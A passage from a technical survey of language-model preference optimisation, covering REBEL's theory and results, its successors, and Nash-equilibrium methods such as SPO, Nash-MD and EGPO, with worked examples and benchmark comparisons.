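Up to a constant, this is the gradient of RLOO with two responses per prompt, where each response's reward is measured against the other's. REBEL differs only from the second step on the same batch onward, when the margin is no longer zero and the regression target begins to limit the update. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) notes that its derivation of a GRPO-like method largely overlaps with REBEL's.

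### The regret theorem

Real training fits a sample of pairs, so a guarantee that assumes perfect regression everywhere is of limited use. Gao and colleagues prove a bound on regret, the shortfall in average reward compared with some other policy $\pi^*$, under weaker assumptions. Let $\epsilon$ be an upper bound on the mean squared error of the regression in every round, averaged over the kinds of pairs used for training. Let

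$$C=\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}$$

measure how well the base distribution covers the comparison policy. If $\mu$ gives some response only a hundredth of the probability that $\pi^*$ gives it, $C$ is at least 100. With a suitable $\beta$, at least one of the policies from $T$ rounds then has a regret of at most

$$2A\sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal{Y}|}{T}}+\sqrt{10\,C\,\epsilon}$$

where $A$ bounds the size of the fitted advantages and $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of possible responses. The left-hand term shrinks with more rounds. The other does not, because it is the price of training on one distribution and needing accurate predictions on another.

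The theorem turns a reinforcement-learning problem into a supervised one, since a policy that predicts reward differences well must also earn a high reward. It does not guarantee that the regression will succeed. The result applies to some policy produced during training, not necessarily the last, and it concerns the reward model's scores, which may not reflect quality. It also does not guarantee exploration. If the best responses almost never appear under $\mu$, then $C$ is enormous and the bound is too loose to show that training will reach them.

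Even in favourable cases, the bound is too loose to predict the result of a real run. With $\epsilon=0.01$ and $C=100$, the coverage term alone is 3.2 points of reward. For a 53-token summary and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, bringing the other term below $A/2$ takes over 9,000 rounds. Unlike real language model training, the proof also starts from a policy that gives every response equal probability.

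Gao and colleagues extend REBEL to intransitive preferences by replacing the reward with a response's win rate against the current policy, but the guarantee then requires $\mu$ to cover every possible competing policy.

### Results on summarisation

Gao and colleagues tested REBEL on TL;DR with Pythia models of three sizes. GPT-4 compared the summaries for 600 posts with human-written ones.

| Method | 1.4B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
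|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 24.9% | 28.2% | 45.2% |
| Offline DPO | 42.7% | 53.7% | 68.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 47.2% | 63.1% | not tested |
| RLOO, two responses | not tested | not tested | 74.2% (copied) |
| RLOO, four responses | not tested | not tested | 77.9% (copied) |
| PPO | 51.7% | 67.4% | 77.6% (copied) |
| REBEL | 55.1% | 70.2% | 78.1% |

At 6.9 billion parameters, the RLOO figures come from *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024) and the PPO figure from *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024). The top three results are effectively tied, since the differences between them are smaller than the 1.7-point standard deviation across REBEL's seeds. The comparisons at the two smaller sizes are more informative because Gao and colleagues ran every method themselves, with three seeds each.

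Offline DPO trained on existing human preference pairs, so the data and the annotator contributed to its deficit as well as the loss. Iterative DPO is a better comparison because it used the same loop, reward model and resetting reference as REBEL, but replaced the squared loss with DPO on hard labels. REBEL led it by 7.9 points at 1.4 billion parameters and by 7.1 at 2.8 billion.

REBEL's lead over iterative DPO may not come entirely from its finer signal. The iterative DPO formula that Gao and colleagues print differs from the DPO loss because it multiplies the log-sigmoid by the sign of the reward difference instead of putting the sign inside the sigmoid. For pairs in which the second response wins, the gradient then grows with the model's margin instead of shrinking. This may be only a misprint. They also list a sampling temperature of 0.1. If that applied during training, many pairs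 would have been near-duplicates with tiny reward gaps, and hard labels do worst on such pairs.

REBEL's win rate also depends on $\beta$. At 2.8 billion parameters, it was 70.2% with $\beta=1$, but 62.5% with $\beta=0.5$ and 59.9% with $\beta\approx1.4$. A poor choice of $\beta$ can therefore lower the win rate by more than REBEL's lead over iterative DPO. Gao and colleagues report only one value of $\beta$ for iterative DPO, 0.05. Oddly, REBEL's KL divergence from the SFT model was 29.0 at $\beta=1$ and only 16.9 at $\beta=0.5$, although a smaller $\beta$ should let the policy move further.

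Gao and colleagues measured time and peak memory on batches of 512 prompts with the 2.8-billion-parameter model. REBEL, iterative DPO and RLOO with two responses needed about the same time and memory, since all three generate two responses per prompt and train one network. PPO was slower and needed more memory because it also trains a value network, and RLOO with four responses was slower because it generates twice as much text. Offline DPO needed less time and memory than REBEL but was much less effective.

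### Three rounds on Llama 3

For general chat, Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts. In each round, the policy generated five responses to every prompt, the reward model ArmoRM scored them, and the best and worst formed a pair. The DPO baseline trained for one pass on the same pairs used in REBEL's first round.

| Model | LC win rate | Raw win rate | Arena-Hard |
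|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.9% | 22.6% | 22.3 |
| DPO | 44.9% | 41.6% | 34.0 |
| REBEL, round 1 | 48.3% | 41.8% | 34.5 |
| REBEL, round 2 | 50.0% | 48.5% | 30.4 |
| REBEL, round 3 | 49.7% | 48.1% | 30.0 |

On identical data, REBEL beat DPO by 3.4 points on the length-controlled (LC) win rate and by almost nothing on the other two measures. A different seed can move the LC win rate by about that much, as Xie and colleagues warned. The second round raised the raw win rate by another 6.7 points but the LC win rate by only 1.7. Over the two later rounds, the Arena-Hard score fell from 34.5 to 30.0. Gao and colleagues suspect overfitting to the training prompts, which were the same in every round. Another possible cause is drift from the starting model, which this run did not penalise ($\gamma=0$).

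Gao and colleagues describe $\beta=1$ as the best value in all their experiments, but this run used $10^{-6}$, $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-2}$ in its three rounds. ArmoRM's scores are typically between 0.1 and 0.2, and a gap of 0.05 gives target margins of 50,000, 500 and 5. No policy gets close to a margin of 50,000 in one pass over the data, so the squared loss in the first round was almost linear in the margin. Each pair therefore changed the policy in proportion to its reward gap, limited only by the learning rate. That round produced about three quarters of the eventual gain in raw win rate and over 90% of the gain in LC win rate, so most of the benefit came from weighting pairs by their gaps and not from fitting a target.

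A separate chat experiment tests the use of pairs by comparing REBEL with APA, an earlier method. APA also regresses rewards on log-ratios, but it handles one response at a time and treats the normalising constant $Z(x)$ as the same for every prompt. Both methods started from OpenChat-3.5 and used the same reward model and prompts. REBEL had the higher LC win rate, 17.3% against 14.7%, but APA had the higher raw win rate, 14.2% against 12.8%.

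### What other teams found

Matrenok and colleagues compared REBEL with DPO more thoroughly, training 225 models with each method and choosing the best on validation data. They kept the reference fixed, which amounts to a single round of REBEL, and labelled DPO's pairs with the same reward model that supplied REBEL's scores.

| Starting model and prompts | Measure | DPO | REBEL |
|---|---|---|---|
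| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | LC win rate | 47.7% | 46.3% |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | LC win rate | 39.4% | 39.5% |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | LC win rate | 42.1% | 40.7% |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | LC win rate | 38.8% | 31.5% |
| Llama 8B, LeetCode | tests passed | 30.2% | 26.1% |

REBEL matched or trailed DPO in every comparison. The LeetCode result is the most surprising because the reward there is the share of tests a program passes. The difference in reward between two programs is therefore meaningful, and hard labels discard its size, but DPO still did better.

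REBEL did have one advantage over DPO, whose best Llama model had an implied reward that rose with answer length, while REBEL's showed no such trend. ArmoRM's developers trained its scores to counteract length bias, and Matrenok and colleagues suggest that some of this correction is lost when the scores become win-or-lose labels. This loss would also explain why REBEL led in the Llama 3 experiment only in the length-corrected results.

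Gao and colleagues had left open whether another loss would work better than the squared one. Sun, Zhang and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) provide evidence that it would in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*. They compared five losses on Llama 3 models, including the three in the table below. They took a large reward model's scores as the true reward, both to label the data and to evaluate the results. Their squared loss is the same as REBEL's with a fixed reference when there are two responses per prompt, and is equivalent to RLOO when there are four online responses. The table gives win rates against the SFT model on prompts of the same kind as in training.

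| Setting | DPO, hard labels | Soft labels | Squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, offline, two responses | 70.5% | 69.1% | 63.3% |
| 70B, offline, two responses | 81.7% | 78.7% | 72.1% |
| 8B, online, four responses | not tested | 78.6% | 77.9% |
| 70B, online, four responses | not tested | 85.7% | 78.5% |

Soft labels and the squared loss use the same reward gaps and aim at the same margins, so the difference between them must come from how the losses behave during training. The squared loss has no limit on how strongly it responds to large gaps, and it was less stable in the online runs. Its reward rose more slowly, its KL divergence grew faster, and training collapsed partway through one run. Offline, hard labels did at least as well as soft ones, which suggests that the size of the gap contributed little in that setting.

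The quality of the scores affected the win rate far more than the choice of loss. When Sun and colleagues replaced the true judge with a reward model trained on its preferences, the online 8B win rate dropped to 57.3% with either loss. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) adapts REBEL to unreliable scores by minimising the worst-case loss over data distributions close to the observed one.

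### Conversations with several turns

In a long conversation, each reply affects what the user asks next, and a reward model can best judge the whole exchange. The usual shortcut is to train only on the last reply and treat everything before it as the prompt. But if another model wrote those earlier turns, the policy never practises continuing the conversations it would itself create. REFUEL, which Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Regressing the Relative Future*, extends REBEL to this case:

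1. Let the current policy hold a conversation with a simulated user, and pick one of its turns at random.
2. Go back to that turn and have the policy write a second, independent reply.
3. Continue the conversation from each reply to the end, using the current policy throughout.
4. Score both complete conversations.
5. Regress the difference between the scores on the log-ratio margin of the two replies at the chosen turn.

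The difference between the final scores is a noisy but unbiased estimate of how much better one reply is than the other in the long run. The regression averages out the noise, so REBEL doesn't need a second network to predict this value.

Gao, Zhan and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct in this way, with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct simulating the user. They also trained DPO and REBEL models on four other kinds of data. GPT-4 compared the resulting models with the starting model in 500 five-turn conversations.

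| Training data | DPO | REBEL |
|---|---|---|
| Last turn only, existing conversations and replies | 45.8% | 46.7% |
| Last turn only, existing conversations, new replies | 51.6% | 51.5% |
| Last turn only, new conversations and replies | 53.7% | 54.2% |
| Any turn, existing conversations, new continuations | 52.7% | 54.2% |

Choosing between DPO and REBEL never changed the average win rate by more than 1.5 points, while the choice of data changed it by up to 8. REFUEL's win rate averaged 56.3% after one round and 56.6% after two. Its advantage grew as conversations got longer. It trailed several of the simpler methods on the first turn, but on the fifth its win rate was 59.4% after one round and 58.6% after two, compared with 57.8% for the best REBEL model. It also beat the much larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on the fourth and fifth turns, though the larger model was better on average.

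### Doing without the pair

REBEL must process both responses together because its loss depends on their difference. This takes few computing resources for short summaries, but becomes the main obstacle for long mathematical solutions. In *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), whose team overlaps with REBEL's, measured the resources required by the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on MATH, a dataset of competition problems.

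| Method | Training time | Peak memory | MATH500 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 20.5 hours | 93% | 74.4% | 55.5% |
| GRPO | 20.2 hours | 78% | 73.2% | 55.9% |
| REBEL | 14.7 hours | 99% | 74.6% | 56.9% |
| A\*-PO | 11.0 hours | 77% | 76.2% | 56.3% |

REBEL was accurate and fast, but it used more memory than PPO, whereas on summaries it had used less. It ran out of memory with a context of 16,384 tokens. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* criticizes REBEL for needing both responses to a prompt in the same small batch, which is a practical problem because popular training software splits work into small batches to gain speed.

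Brantley and colleagues' own method, A\*-PO, removes the second response by estimating the constant that REBEL cancels. Before training, the starting model writes eight answers to each problem, and their rewards give

$$\hat V(x)=\beta\log\left(\frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}e^{r(x,y_i)/\beta}\right)$$

which is an estimate of $\beta\log Z(x)$. During training, the policy writes a single answer per problem, and the loss is the squared difference between $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ and $r-\hat V$, with the starting model as a fixed reference.

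Estimating $Z(x)$ can take an enormous number of samples, but here the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and Brantley and colleagues set $\beta=0.5$ for this step. The exponential is then either 1 or 7.4, so no rare response can dominate the average. If two of the eight answers are correct, $\hat V=0.48$, and the loss's target is an increase of 0.52 for correct answers and a decrease of 0.48 for wrong ones, in units of reward. The training step uses a much smaller $\beta$ of 0.001, which turns 0.52 into a log-ratio of about 520, so the target again mainly sets the direction of the update.

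Matrenok and colleagues solve the same problem for rewards of any kind. Their method, QRPO, replaces a response's score with its rank, the share of the starting model's responses that score no higher. Ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1 however the original scores are distributed, so the constant has an exact formula, $Z=\beta(e^{1/\beta}-1)$, and the policy can learn from one response at a time. In their LeetCode experiment, QRPO passed 32.7% of the tests, ahead of DPO and REBEL. *DeepVideo-R1* (2025), which trains models to answer questions about videos, cites REBEL as the motivation for turning GRPO into a regression. In its experiments, regressing the raw reward with a sampled estimate of $Z(x)$ worked less well.

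A\*-PO needs fresh responses for every update, but OAPL, from *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026), does not. It draws a group of responses from a copy of the policy that may be many updates old, uses the group to estimate the constant, and measures log-ratios against that same copy. It needs no importance weights, because the best policy minimises the loss whichever distribution the responses come from. *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic Than You Think* (2026) argues that this does not fully explain OAPL's success. In its analysis, the policy this training targets is more cautious than $\pi_t\,e^{r/\beta}$, particularly for high-scoring responses and small $\beta$. How cautious it is depends on how the developers normalise the rewards. A modified version was less sensitive to $\beta$ than OAPL and more stable with older data.

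## The Nash objective and how to reach it

REBEL and DPO assume that every response $y$ has a score $r(y)$, so they cannot represent a preference cycle between responses A, B and C, which would require $r(A)>r(B)>r(C)>r(A)$. Nash-based methods therefore use a preference model $P(y\succ y'\mid x)$, the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers $y$ to $y'$ as a response to prompt $x$.

### How consistent people produce a cycle

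Nobody has to be confused for a cycle to arise. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, construct one from three people who each rank three responses consistently:

| Person | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $y_3$ | $y_1$ | $y_2$ |
| 2 | $y_2$ | $y_3$ | $y_1$ |
| 3 | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ |

Two of the three prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$, two prefer $y_2$ to $y_3$, and two prefer $y_3$ to $y_1$. Social choice theorists call this cycle Condorcet's paradox. Preference datasets pool the labels of many annotators, so they could contain such cycles even if each annotator is consistent.

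The Bradley-Terry model also rules out many preferences that contain no cycles, because it makes odds multiply. If A beats B two to one and B beats C two to one, A has to beat C four to one, or 80% of the time. If the true figure is 65%, no set of scores fits all three comparisons exactly.

A reward model trained on such data still produces scores. Munos and colleagues prove that the best-fitting scores reproduce each response's average win rate against the responses in the dataset. The response with the highest average win rate therefore gets the highest score, and changing the mix of responses in the dataset can change which response that is.

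### The preference game

Let $P(\pi\succ\pi')$ be the average probability that a response from $\pi$ beats one from $\pi'$. In the preference game, two players each choose a policy and receive its win rate against the other's. The Nash policy has the best worst case:

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}P(\pi\succ\pi')$$

The two win rates sum to one and the players have the same options, so the minimax theorem guarantees a policy that no opponent beats more than half the time. When preferences are cyclic, this policy must randomise.

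In another example from Munos and colleagues, the population has three types of people, and each type has an opinion about only one pair of responses. The share of each type depends on a parameter $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.06$, 27.3% of people prefer $y_2$ to $y_1$, 36.3% prefer $y_1$ to $y_3$, and 36.3% prefer $y_3$ to $y_2$. People with no opinion on a pair choose at random, so $y_2$ beats $y_1$ with probability $0.273+0.727/2=0.637$.

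| Response | Against $y_1$ | Against $y_2$ | Against $y_3$ | Average | Nash probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ | 0.500 | 0.363 | 0.682 | 0.515 | 0.363 |
| $y_2$ | 0.637 | 0.500 | 0.318 | 0.485 | 0.363 |
| $y_3$ | 0.318 | 0.682 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.273 |

In a cycle of three, the Nash probability of each response is proportional to how far the contest between the other two is from even. The win rate of $y_1$ against the Nash policy is

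$$0.363\times0.500+0.363\times0.363+0.273\times0.682=0.500$$

and the same sum for $y_2$ or $y_3$ also gives 0.500, so no opponent can gain an advantage.

A reward model trained on equal numbers of the three responses gives them scores of about 0.06, −0.06 and 0. It predicts that $y_1$ beats $y_2$ 53% of the time, but $y_1$ actually loses 64% of the time. A policy that maximises this reward always writes $y_1$, so it loses 64% of the time to one that always writes $y_2$. Adding a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy lowers the probability of $y_1$ to 99.8% at $\beta=0.01$ and 54% at $\beta=0.1$.

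If $y_2$ made up 60% of the dataset and the others 20% each, $y_3$ would have the highest average win rate (57%) and the highest score. The Nash policy would stay the same, because it depends only on the pairwise probabilities. Munos and colleagues see this as an advantage in multi-round training, since developers can add new data to a preference model without starting again. They acknowledge that with limited data, a preference model's accuracy still depends on which responses it was trained on.

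### Self-play

Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that one model is enough to solve the game. If two copies start out identical, each faces the same opponent and gets the same win rates, so the same update rule keeps them identical. Using one model takes less memory than training two against each other, which also tends to be unstable.

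Their method, SPO (self-play preference optimisation), rewards each response with its win rate against the policy's own samples. For a language model, a round would look like this:

1. Draw several responses to each prompt from the current policy.
2. Compare every response with the others, using the preference model.
3. Take the share of comparisons that a response wins as its reward.
4. Update the policy with any reinforcement-learning algorithm.

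In the idealised version, the update is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\propto\pi_t(y)\,e^{\eta P(y\succ\pi_t)}$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. This is the mirror descent step behind REBEL, except that the reward now changes whenever the policy does. Gao and colleagues adapt REBEL accordingly by drawing a third response from the policy and comparing the other two with it. The regression target is the difference between their probabilities of beating the third.

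Swamy and colleagues tested SPO on small decision problems and simulated robots, not on language models. When they combined three groups of people into a population with cyclic preferences, SPO came very close to the exact Nash policy, while a method with a continually updated reward model nearly always settled on a single option. When the labels came from a true reward function, SPO learned at least as efficiently as the reward-model method. With randomly flipped labels, SPO did noticeably worse on some tasks, probably because a reward model averages out some of the noise.

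### Why the latest policy cycles and the average converges

Suppose the policy in the three-response example writes $y_1$ 80% of the time and each of the others 10%. The win rates against it are 50% for $y_1$, 59% for $y_2$ and 37% for $y_3$, so self-play moves probability towards $y_2$. Once $y_2$ dominates, $y_3$ has the highest win rate and replaces it, and then $y_1$ replaces $y_3$.

This process does not settle down on its own. The update changes the KL divergence between the Nash policy and the current policy by

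$$\log\sum_y\pi_t(y)\,e^{\eta P(y\succ\pi_t)}-\eta P(\pi^*\succ\pi_t)$$

Every response in the example wins half its comparisons with $\pi^*$, so the subtracted term is $\eta/2$. The average exponent in the sum is also $\eta/2$, because a policy beats itself half the time. The logarithm of an average of exponentials is at least the average exponent, so the divergence never shrinks. It grows whenever the win rates differ, so the policy spirals outwards.

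The simulated robots behaved the same way. Swamy and colleagues trained a four-legged robot on a cyclic preference over directions, and its destination moved in full circles as it trained.

The average of all the policies does converge. Mirror descent has low regret, which means that no fixed response would have scored much better against the same sequence of opponents than the policies themselves did. The policies scored exactly one half against themselves, so for every response $y$

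$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}P(y\succ\pi_t)\le\frac12+\frac{\mathrm{Reg}(T)}{T}$$

The left side is the win rate of $y$ against the average policy. With a suitable step size, its excess over one half shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$.

To use the average policy, a developer would have to keep every checkpoint and pick one at random for each prompt. An 8-billion-parameter model takes up about 16 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, so 1,000 checkpoints would need about 16 terabytes. Averaging the weights gives a single model, but its output is not the average of the checkpoints' outputs. Later methods are therefore designed for *last-iterate convergence*, in which the final policy itself approaches the target.

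### Nash-MD

Munos and colleagues achieve this by adding a KL penalty for both players. The first player's payoff becomes

$$P(\pi\succ\pi')-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

This game has exactly one equilibrium. Its formula is the one from the DPO derivation, with the win rate against the equilibrium policy in place of the reward:

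$$\pi^*_\beta(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{P(y\succ\pi^*_\beta)/\beta}$$

With a uniform reference and $\beta=0.1$, the example's equilibrium probabilities are 0.374, 0.322 and 0.304, so the penalty changes the target as well as stabilising training.

Their algorithm, Nash-MD, first forms a geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference, then takes a self-play step from that mixture, with the mixture as the opponent:

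$$\tilde\pi_t\propto\pi_t^{1-\eta\beta}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\eta\beta},\qquad \pi_{t+1}\propto\tilde\pi_t\,e^{\eta P(y\succ\tilde\pi_t)}$$

Each step shrinks the KL divergence from the equilibrium by a factor of $1-\eta\beta$ and adds an error of at most $2\eta^2$. With a step size that decreases over time, the divergence after $T$ steps is at most $8/(\beta^2(T+1))$. At $\beta=0.008$, the value used in the experiments, this bound is 12.5 after 10,000 steps, and reducing it to 0.1 takes 1.25 million steps. The theorem therefore guarantees eventual convergence, but not that a real training run gets close to the equilibrium.

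A language model cannot sample from the geometric mixture of whole responses, so the practical version mixes the two models' log-probabilities for each next token. For example, suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the policy gives one of them 80% while the reference gives it 20%. With a mixing weight of 0.125 on the reference, the mixture gives that token 74%. Training uses an ordinary policy gradient instead of the exact update.

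Munos and colleagues tried this on TL;DR summaries with a 3-billion-parameter preference model. They varied the SFT model's weight in the opponent from 0 (pure self-play) to 1 (always the SFT model). PaLM 2 Large judged 2,000 comparisons for each pair of models.

| Weight on the SFT model | Win rate against SFT | Win rate against RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.3% | 48.9% |
| 0.125 | 98.2% | 59.8% |
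| 0.25 | 98.9% | 51.9% |
| 0.375 | 98.7% | 56.1% |
| 0.5 | 98.5% | 50.1% |
| 0.625 | 98.2% | 43.6% |
| 0.75 | 96.5% | 28.4% |
| 1 | 94.3% | 14.8% |

The model with a small weight, 0.125, beat all 13 others in the experiment. The drop to 51.9% at the next weight is larger than the sampling error of 2.3 points, which suggests that results vary considerably between runs. The RLHF model had a different KL strength and its own reward model. Munos and colleagues say they wanted to show how the approach works, not that it is superior.

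The model trained only against the SFT model did worst even against the SFT model. It seems to have optimised too little, since it also scored lower than self-play on its own training objective, the KL-penalised win rate according to the training preference model (93.3% against 98.1%). Nearly every decent response beats a weak opponent, so the win rate gives little signal about which responses are best. Munos and colleagues suspect instead that the model overfitted to this opponent.

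### Faster convergence

Several later methods also stop the cycling, and their guarantees differ in what converges and to which target.

| Method | What counters the cycling | What converges | Distance from the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPO | averaging | average policy, to the Nash policy | shrinks as $1/\sqrt T$ |
| Nash-MD | reference mixed into the opponent | latest policy, to the KL-regularised equilibrium | shrinks as $1/T$ |
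| MPO | pull towards a reference that resets | latest policy, to the Nash policy | shrinks by a constant factor per step between resets |
| EGPO | looking one step ahead | latest policy, to the KL-regularised equilibrium | shrinks by a constant factor per step |
| OMWU | reusing the last look-ahead | latest policy, to the Nash policy | shrinks by a constant factor per step, after an initial phase |

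In *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) solve the regularised game, make the solution the new reference policy and repeat. They prove that each solution is closer to the Nash policy than the one before. Resetting the reference in this way removes the bias that the KL penalty introduces, whereas with a fixed reward it concentrates the policy on the highest-scoring response.

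In an experiment that trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to give safer answers, GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the SFT model's 51.8% of the time after one round and 79.5% after three. Training on the same number of prompts without self-play gave a win rate of only 30.1%, with many ties. Keeping the reference model fixed also worked less well than resetting it, but this is weak evidence about Nash policies, because resetting weakens the pull towards the starting model whether or not preferences are cyclic.

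*Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) computes each update twice. It first takes a trial self-play step, then returns to the original policy and takes the real step using win rates against the trial policy. This counteracts the outward spiral because the policy responds to where its opponent is about to move. The guarantee requires a step size of at most $1/(\beta+2N+1)$ for $N$ possible responses. With only 1,000 responses and $\beta=0.1$, halving the bound takes about 14,000 updates, and a language model has far more possible responses.

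In an experiment with 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models, the best EGPO checkpoint beat the reference model 77.4% of the time, compared with 72.9% for Nash-MD and 71.9% for MPO. In direct comparisons with MPO, EGPO won between 50.6% and 53.1% of the time, depending on the checkpoints. The preference model that labelled the training data also judged these comparisons.

Optimistic multiplicative weights update (OMWU) avoids the extra comparisons by reusing the win rates from the previous look-ahead, and it needs no KL penalty. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves that OMWU converges if some Nash policy gives every response a positive probability. The three-response example meets this condition, but a language model almost certainly does not, because it can write gibberish that loses to every sensible answer. The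 paper also cites a proof that the last iterate of OMWU and similar algorithms can converge arbitrarily slowly, even in games with two actions per player.

### When iterative Nash training explores too little

These convergence results mostly assume that the win rates are known. In practice, they have to be estimated from responses the policy generates. SPPO, DNO, INPO and online IPO turn the Nash updates into losses on these sampled responses.

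Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, show that INPO can miss important responses for a very long time. They construct a game in which, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy remains far from the equilibrium for as long as

$$4n(T+1)\le\delta\,e^{1/(4\beta)}$$

where $n$ is the batch size and $T$ the number of rounds. With $\beta=0.01$ and $\delta=0.5$, this covers about 9 billion samples. With $\beta=0.1$ it covers fewer than two, so the result matters only when $\beta$ is small. Xie and colleagues proved a similar result for online DPO, but exploration is harder in a game. The policy must find good responses and also the responses that beat its own, since it may look unbeatable only because it has never met a strong opponent.

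Their remedy, ENPO, repeats three steps:

1. Collect pairs with one response from an earlier policy and one from an "explorer" policy, and estimate how often each response beats the current policy.
2. Fit the next policy to the mirror descent update, with an extra term that raises the probability of the policy's own recent responses.
3. Choose a new explorer that favours responses on which the new policy and some alternative disagree most, relative to how well the existing data settle the matter.

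The extra term in the second step has the opposite sign to the exploration term in XPO. It keeps the policy close to its predecessor, while the explorer handles exploration. The number of samples ENPO needs no longer grows exponentially as $\beta$ shrinks, but the theoretical version needs a batch size that grows roughly as the cube of the round number.

DENPO, the practical version, uses a cheaper stand-in for the explorer. Nan and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three rounds and report averages over three runs:

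| Method | LC win rate | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.6% | 36.4 |
| XPO | 40.8% | 45.3 |
| INPO, default step size | 45.8% | 50.8 |
| DENPO, default step size | 44.3% | 50.7 |
| INPO, eight times the step size | 26.8% | 17.7 |
| DENPO, eight times the step size | 47.9% | 55.1 |

DENPO had no advantage over INPO at the default step size. It did better with larger steps, where INPO's performance collapsed, which suggests that much of the benefit may come from the stabilising term and not from better exploration. The labels came from a reward model that scores responses individually, so they contain no preference cycles, and the experiment does not test the main reason for using a Nash objective.

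### How often are preferences cyclic?

Papers on Nash methods often cite Kenneth May's 1954 study of group preferences and Amos Tversky's 1969 study of individuals. Neither study examined language model responses, and the more recent evidence is limited.

The results of Zhou and colleagues put all the methods and the reference model in a single order, with EGPO first, and each beats everything below it. They report "non-transitive behavior" in their preference model because MPO did worse than Nash-MD against the reference model but beat Nash-MD in direct comparisons, which is not a cycle. Among the 14 models that Munos and colleagues compared, the only cycles involve four models whose win rates against one another are within 1.2 points of 50%, a difference smaller than the sampling error. Both comparisons average over many prompts and use a single judge, so they could hide cycles on particular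 prompts or between groups of people.

### Is the Nash policy a good compromise?

Social choice theorists studied this solution long before language models, under names such as the Minimax Winner. Swamy and colleagues argue for it because it always exists, whereas picking the option that beats the most others often ends in a tie. They add that if two populations have the same Minimax Winner, combining them does not change it, which is useful for merging datasets. They also cite a 2016 result that no rule for picking a single option can have all the consistency properties of the Minimax Winner.

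The Nash objective does not reliably protect diversity when people disagree, although its proponents argue that it does. If half the population prefers A and half prefers B, a small error in a reward model can make the policy always write A, and the same error in a preference model has the same effect. If the estimated preference for A is 51%, the Nash policy without a KL penalty always writes A. That policy needs to randomise only when preferences form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

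Even in a cycle, the Nash policy does not represent groups in proportion to their size. In the three-response example, 27.3% of people favour $y_2$ but the policy writes it 36.3% of the time, while 36.3% favour $y_3$ and the policy writes it 27.3% of the time. Every response loses at least 63% of its comparisons with one of the others. Munos and colleagues nevertheless consider a mixture better aligned with diverse preferences than a policy that always writes $y_1$. Their mixture also changes smoothly with $\varepsilon$, while the reward-maximising choice jumps from $y_1$ to $y_2$ as $\varepsilon$ falls below zero.

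A response that half the population loves and half detests can also have the same average win rate as one that everybody finds acceptable. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) object in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* that a policy that occasionally gives terrible answers can therefore look as good as one that doesn't. They replace the average with risk measures from finance, which give more weight to bad outcomes. In their experiments, safety improved with no statistically significant loss in the ordinary win rate.

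### If preferences are not cyclic

If the Bradley-Terry model is correct and nothing restricts the policy, the highest-scoring response beats every other, so reward maximisation and the Nash objective select the same policy. Gains from Nash training would then have to come from something else, such as better labels. The preference model of Munos and colleagues agreed with people on about 78% of test pairs, and a reward model of the same size on 76%. Developers can also use a preference model to label pairs for DPO, so this advantage does not depend on the Nash objective.

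The two objectives can differ even when preferences contain no cycles. Suppose A beats both B and C 51% of the time, and B beats C 99% of the time. The Nash policy always outputs A, because A beats both alternatives. A reward model trained on equal numbers of comparisons for each pair scores B highest, because B beats C so often. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether the margin of preference should count.

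Even when the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right, a KL penalty can make reward maximisation and the Nash objective favour different policies. Munos and colleagues give three responses scores of 0, $\log 9$ and $\log 2$, and require the policy to write the first twice as often as the second, as a crude stand-in for a strong penalty. Mixing the first two in that ratio earns an average reward of 0.73, more than the 0.69 from always writing the third, but the third wins 50.5% of comparisons with the mixture. The objectives disagree because raising a response's score can increase the average reward without limit but can't raise its win rate above 100%.

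## Training procedures that aim at the Nash policy

Online IPO, SPPO, INPO and DNO approximate the self-play update, or its KL-penalised version, with losses that look much like DPO's. The update is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\propto\pi_t(y)\,e^{P(y\succ\pi_t)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_t$ is the current policy and $\beta$ the inverse of the step size $\eta$. All the losses except SPPO's depend only on the log-ratio margin

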